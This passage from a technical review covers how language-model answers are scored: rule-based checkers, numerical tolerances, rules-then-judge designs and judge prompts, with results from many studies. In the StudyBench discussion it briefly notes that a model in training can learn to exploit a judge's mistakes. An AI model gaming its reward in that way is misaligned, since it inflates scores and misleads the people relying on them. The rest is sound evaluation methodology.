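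The comparison between the two settings of Math-Verify is more reliable because it uses the same 31,266 pairs for both. The settings disagreed on 49.9% of those pairs, so a paper that names Math-Verify without giving its settings omits a detail that could change its scores considerably. The size of that change is unknown, because models don't produce these rewrites in the proportions that Xin tested. Xin recommends reporting the checker's version and settings along with its name.

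Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. Hugging Face had earlier reported that an evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's result suggests that much of the problem has simpler fixes, such as deleting a full stop at the end of an answer.

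The 93.0% partly reflects the design of the test, because about half of the pairs involved whitespace or punctuation. The rejection rates are a fairer guide. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites but only about 3% of all the others, so handling whitespace and punctuation is a real weakness. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, which contributed few failures only because the test had just 634 of them. Sets could easily be the bigger problem on a benchmark where many answers are sets.

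### Why a crash is not a rejection

The cascade in Xin's audit accepted every correct rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but it stopped with an error on the remaining 12.7%. Many programs would record those errors as "incorrect", which confuses a crash with a wrong rejection. A wrong rejection means somebody needs to improve a rule, whereas a crash gives no information about the answer, so the researcher can send the answer to another checker or to a person.

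Counting crashes as rejections can also make a bad checker look good. If a program crashes on every set, all wrong sets count as rejected and its FPR is zero, even though it has compared nothing. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that receive a verdict, and calculates error rates only over those inputs. The cascade's coverage on sets was zero, so it has no error rate for sets.

Dropping the crashes from the data instead could bias the score, because the cascade crashed on all of the sets and all of the unreduced fractions. The score would then cover only questions with simpler answers, which may well be easier questions.

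A related mistake is to give a checker input it wasn't built for. The string normaliser accepted none of the 19,952 boxed answers Xin gave it, because another program is supposed to remove the box first. The LaTeX setting of Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of them. When the answer began with "The answer is", the three checkers for which Xin reports results accepted between 28.2% and 48.9%. Xin doesn't count these results as defects, but a researcher who paired a checker with an incompatible extraction program would still get wrong labels.

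### How many correct answers the rules reject in practice

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. A small reasoning model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and about 226,000 of its responses contained a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models compared each of these responses with the answer key, and both accepted 87,000 (38.5%). The researchers read 200 of the accepted responses and found one mistake, an answer with a missing part.

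The 38.5% is a share of the *rejected* responses, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model produced about a million responses, so the checker wrongly rejected about 9% of the total. The FNR was about 10% if nearly all the other responses were correct and accepted, and higher if fewer were. As with Zhu and Kang's 16.4%, the share of rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on how often the model is right. The audit also excludes responses without a box, so it doesn't count any correct answers that the program could not find.

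Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven categories. Language differences were the most common, followed by formatting and then notation. The examples below are theirs.

| Category | Key | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | *k* < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
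| Representation of numbers | 10³ | 1000 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | … + π*k* | … + *n*π |

A better program could handle several of these cases. Others depend on the question, which most rule-based checkers never use. "Odd" is a complete answer only if the question makes clear that it describes the number of participants, and π*k* matches *n*π only if both letters stand for an arbitrary integer. This dependence on the question is the main argument for using a language model somewhere in the comparison.

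Huang and colleagues measured the error rates more directly. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to mark them against the key. They first checked on a sample of 1,000 that its marks agreed closely with those of two people (a kappa of 0.93). Three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more but an average TPR of only 86%. The TPR was lower for stronger models' answers. The researchers think this is because only strong models can solve the questions with complicated answers, which rules handle worst. On a dataset that includes physics and finance, the TPR was between 35% and 58%.

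The rules do worst on questions chosen to be hard to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several checkers on 750 answers from three models to 250 such problems, which Xu and colleagues had assembled. The simplest program accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers. Math-Verify accepted 38.6% when used directly, with an FPR of 1.6%, and 68.4% when used through the training framework verl, with an FPR of 0.0%. This supports Xin's finding that the settings matter, this time with answers from real models. The two versions handled lists differently, and the direct one rejected two correct lists because their parts were in a different order.

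Ma and colleagues report an even larger gap between rules and a language model, but their figure needs more caution. They trained a small model to compare answers with a key, using labels from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then tested it on 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted. The small model agreed with Gemini on 78.7% of them, and a rule-based checker agreed on 22.2%. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, which the rules would have been right to reject. The small model also had an advantage because it had learned from Gemini's labels. And since the sample contains no answers that Gemini rejected, the test doesn't measure how often either checker accepts wrong answers, and a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

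Tao and colleagues tested the same small model and measured both kinds of error. On their 750 hard-to-check answers, it had a TPR of 49.5% and an FPR of 6.3%, for a J of 0.43. Math-Verify scored slightly lower when used directly (0.37) but much higher when used through verl (0.68). A well-configured set of rules can therefore beat a trained language model, even on questions chosen to be difficult for rules.

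### Rules first, then a judge for the rejects

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones, so a common design uses a language model to recheck only the answers they reject. Any answer the checker accepts is labeled "correct". For the rest, the language model compares the answer with the key, and its verdict becomes the label.

Applying the rules first saves computation, because the judge handles only part of the data. Xu and colleagues used a small judge this way during training and report that it added about 6% to the computation. The rules can also keep a weak judge from making mistakes on easy cases. One small reasoning model that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 22% of correct answers on a standard mathematics dataset when it worked alone, apparently because it overthought simple comparisons. When the rules were applied first, the combination rejected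 only 2.4%.

The weakness of the design is that the judge can only add acceptances. Let TPRᵣ and FPRᵣ be the error rates of the rules, and let *t* and *f* be the judge's TPR and FPR on the answers that the rules rejected. For the two stages together,

TPR = TPRᵣ + (1 − TPRᵣ) · *t*

FPR = FPRᵣ + (1 − FPRᵣ) · *f*.

Neither rate can be lower than it was for the rules alone, so adding the judge can't lower the pass rate. If FPRᵣ is close to zero, the FPR of the whole system is nearly equal to *f*. The rules can't prevent the judge's false positives, because the judge sees only answers the rules have rejected and its verdict overrides theirs.

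Suppose the rules have a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0, and the judge has a *t* of 0.6 and an *f* of 0.05. For 1,000 answers, the result depends on how good the model is.

| True accuracy | Accepted by the rules | Correct answers the judge adds | Wrong answers the judge adds | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 516 | 50 | 20 | 58.6% |
| 20% | 172 | 17 | 40 | 22.9% |

For the stronger model, the judge improves the score, which would have been 51.6% with the rules alone. For the weaker one, most of the answers the judge adds are wrong, and a score that was 2.8 points too low becomes 2.9 points too high, though J still improves slightly. Adding the judge raises J when (1 − TPRᵣ) · *t* is greater than (1 − FPRᵣ) · *f*, which in this example requires *f* to be below 0.084. If the rules had a TPR of only 0.47, as Math-Verify did on Huang and colleagues' dataset that includes physics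 and finance, *f* could be as high as about 0.32. The judge is therefore most useful when the rules reject many correct answers, and it can do harm when they reject few.

Huang and colleagues found that, among the rejected answers that the small reasoning model accepted in this second stage, 68% on average were correct, and only 52% in the most difficult dataset. On that dataset, using this model after Math-Verify raised the TPR from 87.7% to 90.3% but lowered the precision from 98.8% to 95.4%. Ma and colleagues' trained model did much better in the same position, with a TPR of 97.6% and a precision of 98.0%. So the design can work well, but the result depends on the judge. A later section covers the errors that judges make in this role.

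*StudyBench* shows how much can depend on the second stage. Chen and colleagues applied their nine types of rule to 6,720 answers from one model, then used a DeepSeek model to judge the answers that the rules had not accepted. The rules accepted 739 answers and the judge accepted another 1,753, raising the pass rate from 11.0% to 37.1%. The answers accepted by the judge were mostly equations, numbers, intervals, tuples and short phrases. Some differed from the key in more than format, because the judge's instructions allowed an error of about 2% on questions that ask for an estimate.

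Chen and colleagues report a true positive rate of 29.65% for the rules, which assumes that the judge made no mistakes. They also assumed, without running the judge on them, that it would have accepted all 739 answers that had already passed the rules. If the judge accepted every correct answer it saw and 5% of the wrong ones, about 220 of its 1,753 acceptances would be false, and the true pass rate would be about 34%. When the labels serve as a training signal, the researchers use only the rules, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

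Anyone who uses this design should report the pass rate both with and without the judge. If the rules almost never accept a wrong answer and the key is right, the rate without the judge is close to a lower limit on the model's accuracy. The rate with the judge is not an upper limit, because the judge can also reject correct answers. A person checking the labels should spend most of the time on answers that only the judge accepted, because nearly all of the false positives will be there.

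A judge that accepts differences of format can also accept wrong content. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the response gives only some of the solutions listed in the key. All three rule-based programs rejected the response, but OpenAI's o3 accepted it. In a two-stage system, o3's verdict would have stood.

### When the format is part of the task

A badly formatted answer should fail if a program will read the output and can't parse it, even if a person would understand it. Suppose a model extracts speeds from documents and a program loads them into a numerical column of a database. "Twenty-four kilometres an hour" is then a failure, and a judge that accepts it produces the wrong label. The best checker for such a task is the program that will receive the output, or at least the same parser with the same settings.

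Scoring format strictly distorts the result if a person will read the answer, or if the purpose is to find out what the model can work out. A model that solves every problem but omits the box around its answer would score zero. Strict scoring also favours models that happened to be trained on the expected format, which can change how the models rank.

Many tasks require both a correct answer and a particular format, and it is better to label the two separately. Cheng and colleagues do this in training, with one score for whether the answer is right and another for format, which is 1 if the checker can reliably find a reasoning part and a final answer, and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues instead deduct half a point when their program finds no final answer, which encourages the model to mark its answers clearly. For evaluation, the simplest solution is to add a third label, "unreadable", to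 "correct" and "incorrect". Whoever uses the labels can then decide whether an unreadable answer counts as a failure.

A separate label also helps reveal faults in the experiment. In one of Chen and colleagues' training runs, a limit on response length cut off 57% of responses, and the reward collapsed. They fixed this by doubling the limit. If the records had shown only "incorrect", someone could easily have concluded that the model was bad at physics.

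## Setting how much numerical error to forgive

A checker that compares the number in a response with the one in the answer key needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept. If the tolerance is too small, the checker fails correct answers that were rounded differently, and if it is too large, the checker passes wrong answers. In the cycling problem, the correct answer is 24 km/h and the typical mistake is 25 km/h, which is only 4.2% too high. Studies of chart reading usually allow an error of 5%, a tolerance that would label this mistake a success.

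### Four definitions of "close enough"

Let *x* be the candidate answer and *r* the reference answer. The common rules are:

- Absolute tolerance: |*x* − *r*| ≤ *α*, where *α* has the same units as the answer.
- Relative tolerance: |*x* − *r*| ≤ *ρ*|*r*|, where *ρ* is a fraction such as 1%.
- Combined tolerance: |*x* − *r*| ≤ *α* + *ρ*|*r*|.
- Significant figures: round *x* and *r* to the same number of significant figures and require the results to be equal. To two figures, 24.3 matches 24 but 24.6 does not.

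The combined rule allows an error of *α* when the reference is 0 and acts much like a relative tolerance when the reference is large. With *α* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 1%, the absolute and relative parts are equal at |*r*| = 1. Some checkers use the larger of the two parts instead of their sum, which allows at least half as much error. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for reading documents, does something similar for charts without printed values. For charts with printed values, it allows an error of 1% of the candidate or the reference, whichever is larger, so swapping the two numbers can't change the verdict.

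### Where each rule fails

| Reference | Candidate | Rule | Allowed error | Actual error | Verdict | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | Relative, 1% | 0 | 0.000001 | Fails | Usually |
| 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴ | Absolute, 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | Passes | No |
| 2005 (a year) | 1998 | Relative, 1% | 20.05 | 7 | Passes | No |
| 10,000 (a count) | 10,001 | Relative, 0.01% | 1 | 1 | Passes | No |
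| 0.33 (rounded) | 0.33333 | Relative, 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00333 | Fails | Yes |

A relative tolerance allows no error when the reference is 0, and code that divides by the reference will crash. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) prevents the crash by dividing by at least 10⁻⁸. But with its 5% tolerance, the largest error allowed is then only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost any answer other than exactly 0 still fails. Questions whose answer may be 0 need an absolute tolerance.

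Absolute tolerances fail on very small quantities. The second row of the table is from *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 350 chemistry calculations. The model's answer was about a thousand times too large, but it differed from the correct answer by only a tiny amount. The combined rule doesn't solve this, because it always allows an error of at least *α*. A single value of *α* can suit a whole benchmark only if all the answers are of similar size.

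Relative tolerances make sense only for quantities with a meaningful zero. Calendar years count from an arbitrary date, so a 1% tolerance on 2005 accepts every year from 1985 to 2025. For temperature, the tolerance depends on the scale, since 1% of 20 °C is 0.2 degrees but 1% of the same temperature in kelvin (293.15 K) is almost 3 degrees. *EvoChart* (2024), a chart-reading benchmark, notes that the usual 5% rule treats 1995 and 2008 as matching answers. It therefore labels each question "strict" or "flex" when the question is written and applies the 5% only to values that the reader has to estimate.

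A relative tolerance can accept wrong whole numbers when they are large enough. The SymPy cascade, one of the four checkers that Xin audited, uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. Xin tested the checkers on answers that were off by exactly one. The cascade rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers accepted none.

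The change is that abrupt because an error of 1 falls within the tolerance exactly when the reference is at least 1/*ρ*. Off-by-one answers therefore pass for references of 100 or more at a tolerance of 1%, and for references of 20 or more at 5%, which is why 25 passes when the reference is 24. The cascade's overall false-positive rate in this test was 16.0%, which is the share of the 1,287 references that were 10,000 or more. If every reference had been below 10,000, the test would have found no false positives. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, so the checker should require an exact match whenever the reference is an exact count.

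A key can also be less precise than the answer. If the key gives one third as 0.33, a model that answers 0.33333 narrowly fails at a 1% tolerance, even though its answer is more accurate. Rounding to two significant figures can change a number by almost 5%, and rounding to three by almost 0.5%, so a 1% tolerance is safe only if the keys have at least three significant figures. A good fix is to set *α* to half a unit in the key's last decimal place, which is 0.005 for a key of 0.33.

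Comparing significant figures would also accept 0.33333, but it can reject numbers that are nearly equal. A reference of 0.3349 and a candidate of 0.3351 differ by less than 0.1%, yet to two figures they round to 0.33 and 0.34. The program also needs a rule for how many figures to compare, since a reference of 1000 could have anything from one to four.

With percentages, the effect of an absolute tolerance depends on how the program stores the answer. If *α* is 0.01 and answers are stored as proportions, the tolerance is one percentage point, so 2.9% is accepted when the correct answer is 2%. If they are stored as percentages, the tolerance is a hundredth of a percentage point, and even 2.02% is rejected. A relative tolerance avoids this problem, but its result can depend on how the question is phrased. Suppose the relative tolerance is 1% and the correct share of sound parts is 99%. An answer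 of 98.1% is accepted. If the question asks for the share of faulty parts instead, the equivalent answer is 1.9%, which is rejected because it is nearly twice the correct value of 1%.

Small errors can grow over several steps. A model that multiplies ten numbers and rounds each to three significant figures can be about 5% out in the worst case. Subtraction can be far worse. The difference between 5.04 and 4.96 is 0.08, but after rounding both to two figures it is 0.

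Errors can also grow when a step looks up a category. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calculations for mobile networks, includes tasks where a model predicts a user's position, looks up the signal quality there on a scale from 1 to 15, and calculates a data rate. Moving from 4 to 5 on that scale increases the data carried per unit of bandwidth by 47%, so a small error in the position can push the final number outside any sensible tolerance. The benchmark scores each intermediate value separately, which at least shows where the error began.

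### How the tolerance changes scores and rankings

A larger tolerance can only turn rejections into acceptances, so the pass rate cannot fall. Several studies have rescored the same answers at different tolerances to measure how much it rises. Many of the models they used are old, but the results are still useful evidence about scoring rules.

The choice of tolerance can have a large effect on scores. *ChartAgent* (2025) tested a system for answering questions about charts and reports that its accuracy rose from 40.2% with a tolerance of 0.1% to 79.5% with a tolerance of 15%. Among the ten best-performing systems it compares, the same one led at every setting. Xie and colleagues tested 24 models on their chemistry questions. Between the strictest and loosest settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from about 33% to about 66% and Llama-3.3-70B from about 17% to about 43%, while the models' ranks stayed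 fairly stable.

Stable ranks don't show which tolerance gives the right score. Half of the Gemini 2.5 Flash answers marked correct at the loosest tolerance were marked wrong at the strictest. Some were presumably rounded versions of the correct answer, and others came from a wrong method that happened to give a close number. The sweep can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read a sample of the answers that pass only at the looser tolerance.

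Tong and colleagues found that the effect of a stricter tolerance varied a lot between systems. Their normal scoring gives full credit for errors up to 1%, 0.9 of a point up to 5% and 0.7 up to 10%. When they allowed errors of only up to 0.1%, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8%. The score of a system that could run code, convert units and look up signal quality fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%, because its calculations were mostly exact. The gap between the two grew from 17 points to 27. The size of the gap is not a fair measure of ability, because the tool-using system had information that GPT-4o lacked and was built by the benchmark's own team, but the change in the gap is still informative because it comes entirely from the scoring.

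ADAS, a method that designs agent systems automatically, also changed places with GPT-4o. It scored 5.7 points below GPT-4o under normal scoring but 0.3 points above it under strict scoring, which is effectively a tie. The paper's table of ranks lists GPT-4o ahead in both cases.

*PlotPick* (2026) gives a clearer example of the tolerance deciding a comparison. It compared general models with DePlot, a specialised program that turns charts into tables of numbers. On one dataset, at a tolerance of 1%, Gemini 3 Flash tied with DePlot and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 8.1 points behind it. At 10%, both beat DePlot, Gemini 3 Flash by 2.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by somewhat more. *PlotPick* acknowledges choosing its main tolerance of 5% after seeing the results. On its other dataset, eight of the nine general models beat DePlot at every tolerance.

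The choice of tolerance can change how systems rank when their errors differ in size. Suppose system A gets 80% of the answers exactly right and the rest far off, while system B gets 60% exactly right, another 30% within 3%, and the rest far off. With a tolerance of 0.1%, A scores 80% and B scores 60%, but with a tolerance of 5%, A still scores 80% and B scores 90%. Which system is better depends on what the numbers are for, so researchers should choose the tolerance before they see any scores, and also report scores at a tighter and a looser tolerance.

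### Pall's comparison of three scoring rules

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) changed the whole scoring rule instead of only the tolerance. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, including questions on calculations, dates and the interpretation of rules. Pall scored the same answers in three ways.

The "strict" rule accepts an answer if its text matches the reference closely enough or if the two contain the same set of numbers. For 62 yes-or-no questions, it compares only the yes or no. For the other 344 questions, the second rule uses the verdict of a judge, a small Microsoft model called phi4-mini, whose instructions allow "rounding within 1%". The third rule accepts an answer if either of the first two does, which gives the same labels as applying the strict rule first and sending the answers it rejects to the judge.

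| Model | Strict rule | Judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 89.7% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% |

The rankings under the strict rule and the judge showed no sign of agreement (correlation −0.27). With only twelve models, the negative correlation is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39), so it doesn't show that the rankings are opposed. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from tenth under the strict rule to first under the judge. The DeepSeek model was last under the strict rule, seventh under the judge, and joint first when acceptance by either was enough. It rose because the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that the strict rule had rejected on the questions the judge reviewed. After controlling for task type and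 model, Pall found that response length did not explain which rejected answers the judge accepted.

Neither rule is a reliable measure of correctness. The strict rule can accept a wrong number if most of the surrounding words match. For example, it would accept "within sixty days of receipt" when the reference is "within thirty days of receipt". The judge may therefore have been right to reject some of the answers that had passed the strict rule.

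Pall also ran the judge with its tolerance set to an exact match and to 0.1%. The DeepSeek model ranked second with exact matching, fourth at 0.1% and seventh at 1%, which Pall takes as evidence that ranks depend on the tolerance. Part of this change comes from ties, because Pall counts tied models as occupying one place. The model shared second place with four others, and five models were ahead of it when it ranked fourth.

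Eleven of the twelve models had lower pass rates with a 1% tolerance than with exact matching. LLaMA-3.3-70B dropped from 94.3% to 88.7%, a difference of 23 answers. The looser tolerance can't have caused this, because any answer that matches exactly is also within 1%. The judge must have graded some answers differently because its instructions were worded differently. The DeepSeek model's fall from second to seventh is therefore better evidence that a small judge is inconsistent than that the choice of tolerance matters.

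The judge's errors are large enough to explain much of the reordering. It rejected 38 of LLaMA-3.3-70B's answers that had passed the strict rule, which lowered the model's score by 9.4 points. The judge's scores for all the models span only 7.6 points, so if many of those rejections were mistakes, the model's tenth place means little.

Human checks support this doubt. Pall reviewed 174 answers on which phi4-mini and an earlier judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini on 43% of them overall and on 24 of the 68 calculations. Two other people reviewed a smaller sample without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and they also split nearly evenly between the judges.

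phi4-mini accepted ten of the DeepSeek model's disputed answers that the strict rule rejected. Pall considered seven of those ten wrong, and removing them would lower the DeepSeek model's score under the "either" rule from 98.0% to 96.3%. The other models would lose some answers too, so the DeepSeek model's corrected rank is unknown. The disputed answers are the hardest to judge, so the same error rate probably doesn't apply to all 93.

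The DeepSeek model's last place under the strict rule is also uncertain. The original experiment gave the models different limits on response length and stored only the first few hundred characters of each answer. Pall later reran eleven of the models with the same limit and complete records. The DeepSeek model's strict score rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, which would put it second of the eleven. The scoring rule had not changed, and Pall could not establish why the score rose. The study gives good reason to distrust a ranking based on one scoring set-up, but it does not show that numerical tolerance caused the reversals.

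### Deriving a tolerance from the task

The usual tolerances of 1% and 5% are mostly conventions. A better approach is to work out how much a correct method can differ from the reference, then check which incorrect methods would also pass.

Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, set tolerances for calculations in medical physics, such as the radiation dose from a treatment beam. A program writes each question and computes its exact answer. For each type and level of question, Nusrat took 300 examples and multiplied every decimal input by a random factor within ±0.05%. Nusrat did this 20 times for each example and recorded the largest change in the answer. From 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, Nusrat then chose the smallest tolerance that covered this change in 99% of the examples, plus the rounding of the final answer. The chosen tolerance was 1% for most types of question.

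The same method works on the cycling problem if the speeds are measurements of 30.0 and 20.0 km/h. The average speed for the round trip is

*v* = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two speeds. A change of 0.05% in both inputs changes *v* by at most 0.05%. Rounding the answer to one decimal place adds up to 0.05 km/h, or 0.21%. The total is 0.26%, so the smallest suitable tolerance on Nusrat's list is 0.5%. Answers from 23.88 to 24.12 pass, and 25 fails.

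With another formula, such as 5.04 − 4.96 = 0.08, the same small changes in the inputs can move the answer by 0.005, or about 6%. Even the 5% tolerance would then reject some correct answers. This is a good reason to derive a separate tolerance for each type of question instead of using one for the whole benchmark.

The method assumes that the model keeps enough digits during the calculation. Nusrat doubted this for one type of question, where models have to calculate several distances and round them before using them. This rounding could change the answer by up to 1.0%, so Nusrat widened the tolerance for those questions from 1% to 2%.

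The second half of setting a tolerance is testing it against wrong methods. Nusrat listed 97 specific mistakes, such as leaving out a correction, and calculated the wrong answers they would produce at each level of difficulty. This gave 180 combinations of mistake and level, each tested on 500 sets of inputs. In 146 of them, the mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, and the checker rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers. In another 26, the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, and the checker rejected at most 48%. It never caught a model that left out either of two small instrument corrections in the hardest beam-calibration questions. No tolerance could catch those mistakes while still forgiving ordinary rounding, so detecting them requires checking the working.

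In this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations of one kind, which made its answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. The 1% tolerance caught these errors, but a 5% tolerance would have passed the smaller ones.

A narrow tolerance can still be too loose if the correct answers hardly vary from question to question. In the hardest beam-calibration questions, where the tolerance is only 0.5%, giving the same answer every time passes 29% of the time. Scoring the best constant guess before scoring any model can reveal this problem. It also helps to check that the code applies the tolerance correctly. Nusrat shifted reference answers by 0.9 and 1.1 times the allowed error, 9,000 times each, and confirmed that the checker accepted every 0.9 shift and rejected every 1.1 shift.

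When there is no formula to perturb, the tolerance can be set by how much competent people or methods differ. In *SpatialBench*, a set of biological data-analysis tasks, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) base absolute tolerances of 50 to 100 cells on the variation between reasonable implementations. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) measured how well people estimate unlabelled values on charts, found that their errors were consistently within 2%, and adopted that as the tolerance.

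*ParseBench-2* also bases its tolerance on human reading errors, but for unlabelled charts it allows an error of up to 1% of the value or 2% of the range of values, whichever is larger. The range seems the better basis, because people misjudge a bar's height by a similar distance along the axis whether the bar is short or tall. If the values run from 10 to 1,010, 2% of the smallest value is 0.2, which is too small for anyone to read, while 2% of the range is 20. But an allowance of 20 also accepts an answer of 0 or 30 when the true value is 10, so such a chart can't really test the small values.

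### Computing the tolerance or asking a judge to apply it

Some researchers let the judge set the tolerance, with an instruction such as "allow a small margin of error". The size of the margin is then unknown and may change from one answer to the next. A judge might accept a 3% error in a long calculation that looks careful and reject a 1% error in a short one. If code checks the error instead, it applies the same formula every time, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

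A judge can accept large errors even when its instructions give an exact tolerance. In an early test, Pall used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge with the same instruction about rounding within 1%, then checked 28 of its verdicts by hand. Three were wrong, all on calculations with sound intermediate steps and a wrong conclusion. In one, the judge accepted an answer of 19,000 when the reference was 33,000, an error of 42%. The judge evidently still gave credit for the reasoning.

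A judge can still recognise equivalences that a numerical comparison misses. Xie and colleagues used xVerify, a small model trained to compare answers. It accepted −34.2 for an energy difference when the key was 34.2, which they consider correct because the two answers are chemically equivalent. No reasonable tolerance would have passed this answer, but a judge that ignores signs would accept wrong answers to many other questions.

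A grader needs to check units separately before applying any tolerance. Tong and colleagues give no credit for a unit mismatch, so "30 dBm", a power of one watt, fails against "30 dB", a ratio of 1,000. They also reject any answer whose power of ten differs from the reference's. Taken literally, that rule rejects 9.99 when the reference is 10.0, because 9.99 is 9.99 × 10⁰ and 10.0 is 1.00 × 10¹. Checking the ratio of the two numbers would catch the same large errors without rejecting such close answers.

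For most numerical tasks, it is probably best to have a language model find the final number and its unit, and have code convert the unit and apply the tolerance. *ChartAgent* does something close to this by putting answers into a standard format before computing accuracy. The few remaining errors came from convoluted answers with several numbers or no clear final one. If the program saves the extracted numbers along with the verdicts, anyone who disagrees with the tolerance can rescore the answers without rerunning a model.

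## Asking a judge to compare the answer with a reference

Code can check whether a number is within a tolerance of the reference, but researchers usually use a judge model to compare phrases, formulas and lists. Even when given the right answer, judges have error rates ranging from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the prompt, the type of answer and whether the reference agrees with the judge's own answer.

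### A working judge prompt

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard page for that benchmark, describes a typical set-up. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini reads each response, extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. It must reply in JSON, a format of named fields that a program can read. The prompt, which the benchmark's makers publish with their code, asks for four fields in this order:

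1. the final answer from the response, or "None" if there is no definite one
2. an explanation of whether this answer matches the reference
3. a verdict of yes or no
4. the confidence stated in the response, which the researchers use to study calibration

The order matters because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. After writing "25 km/h", the judge only has to compare two short answers. If it went straight to a verdict, it would have to weigh the whole response, and a page of sensible working could lead it to accept a wrong conclusion, as when Pall's judge accepted 19,000 in place of 33,000. If the program stores the extracted answer, a person can also see whether a wrong verdict came from the extraction or from the comparison.

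The instructions for the second field say "do not attempt to solve the problem" and forbid the judge from arguing for any answer other than the reference. A judge that solves the problem again is comparing the answer with its own solution instead of the reference, and on questions this hard o3-mini's solution would usually be wrong. The judge still needs to see the question to interpret answers such as "odd".

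The prompt instructs the judge to reply yes if the answer matches the reference "or is within a small margin of error for numerical problems". The prompt doesn't specify the margin, so it's unclear whether 25 should pass in the cycling problem. Scale Labs warns that other judges and prompts could give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision, and encourages researchers to document the judge and prompt they use.

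The leaderboard also puts an upper limit on this judge's FPR. The pass rate equals FPR + J · *a*, so unless J is negative, the FPR can't be higher than the pass rate. The weakest model on the leaderboard scores 2.7%, so o3-mini accepted at most about 2.7% of that model's wrong answers. The same reasoning works for any benchmark that some model almost completely fails. The limit may not hold for strong models, whose wrong answers may look more like the key. The top model scores 54.8%, with a margin of ±1.9 points. Sampling 2,500 questions would produce a margin of that size by itself, so the margin doesn't include errors by the judge.

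### Which differences should count

A judge told to accept equivalent answers can still mislabel a response, because the question may ask for a particular form. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to compare responses with references. To find out where judges go wrong, they had experts explain the right label for disputed cases and grouped the explanations into more than 30 patterns. Some patterns come in pairs, where a detail of the question or response reverses the label.

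| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| A formula equivalent to the reference, when the question doesn't ask for a particular form | Correct |
| An equivalent formula that isn't fully simplified, when the question asks for simplification | Incorrect |
| One of several valid answers, when the question doesn't ask for all of them | Correct |
| One of several valid answers, when the question asks for all of them | Incorrect |
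| A wrong answer that the response later corrects | Correct |
| A right answer that the response later replaces with a wrong one | Incorrect |

A prompt can cover most of these cases by telling the judge to check what form of answer the question asks for and how many, and to grade only the last answer given. But Liu and colleagues found no single prompt that worked for every dataset. When they had a strong model judge each response under several prompts, many verdicts disagreed. Some datasets also needed their own prompts, such as one written in Chinese for a set of factual questions in Chinese.

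The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. On a separate set of hard cases, the open model Qwen2.5-72B judged 78.5% correctly with Liu and colleagues' prompt, but only about 63% with the prompt that came with the test. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell less, from 81.8% to 78.6%. Two families of small models that other teams had trained for this job failed to follow the unfamiliar prompt at all, so such models are best used with the prompt they were trained on.

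### Replies with no usable answer

Under the Humanity's Last Exam prompt, the judge records "None" for a response that stops before reaching an answer, then marks it "no". Liu and colleagues instead use a third label, "invalid", for responses that are truncated, garbled or endlessly repetitive, and for those in which the model asks for more information or internet access. This label is much like the "unreadable" label suggested earlier for rule-based checkers.

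Their "invalid" label covers incomplete or faulty questions and reference answers as well as truncated responses. It would be better to label these separately, because a faulty question should be removed from every model's score, whereas a truncated response concerns only one model. The distinction between "invalid" and "incorrect" is also hard to apply consistently, because a response that reasons at length and then declares the question unanswerable counts as incorrect, while one that asks for more information counts as invalid.

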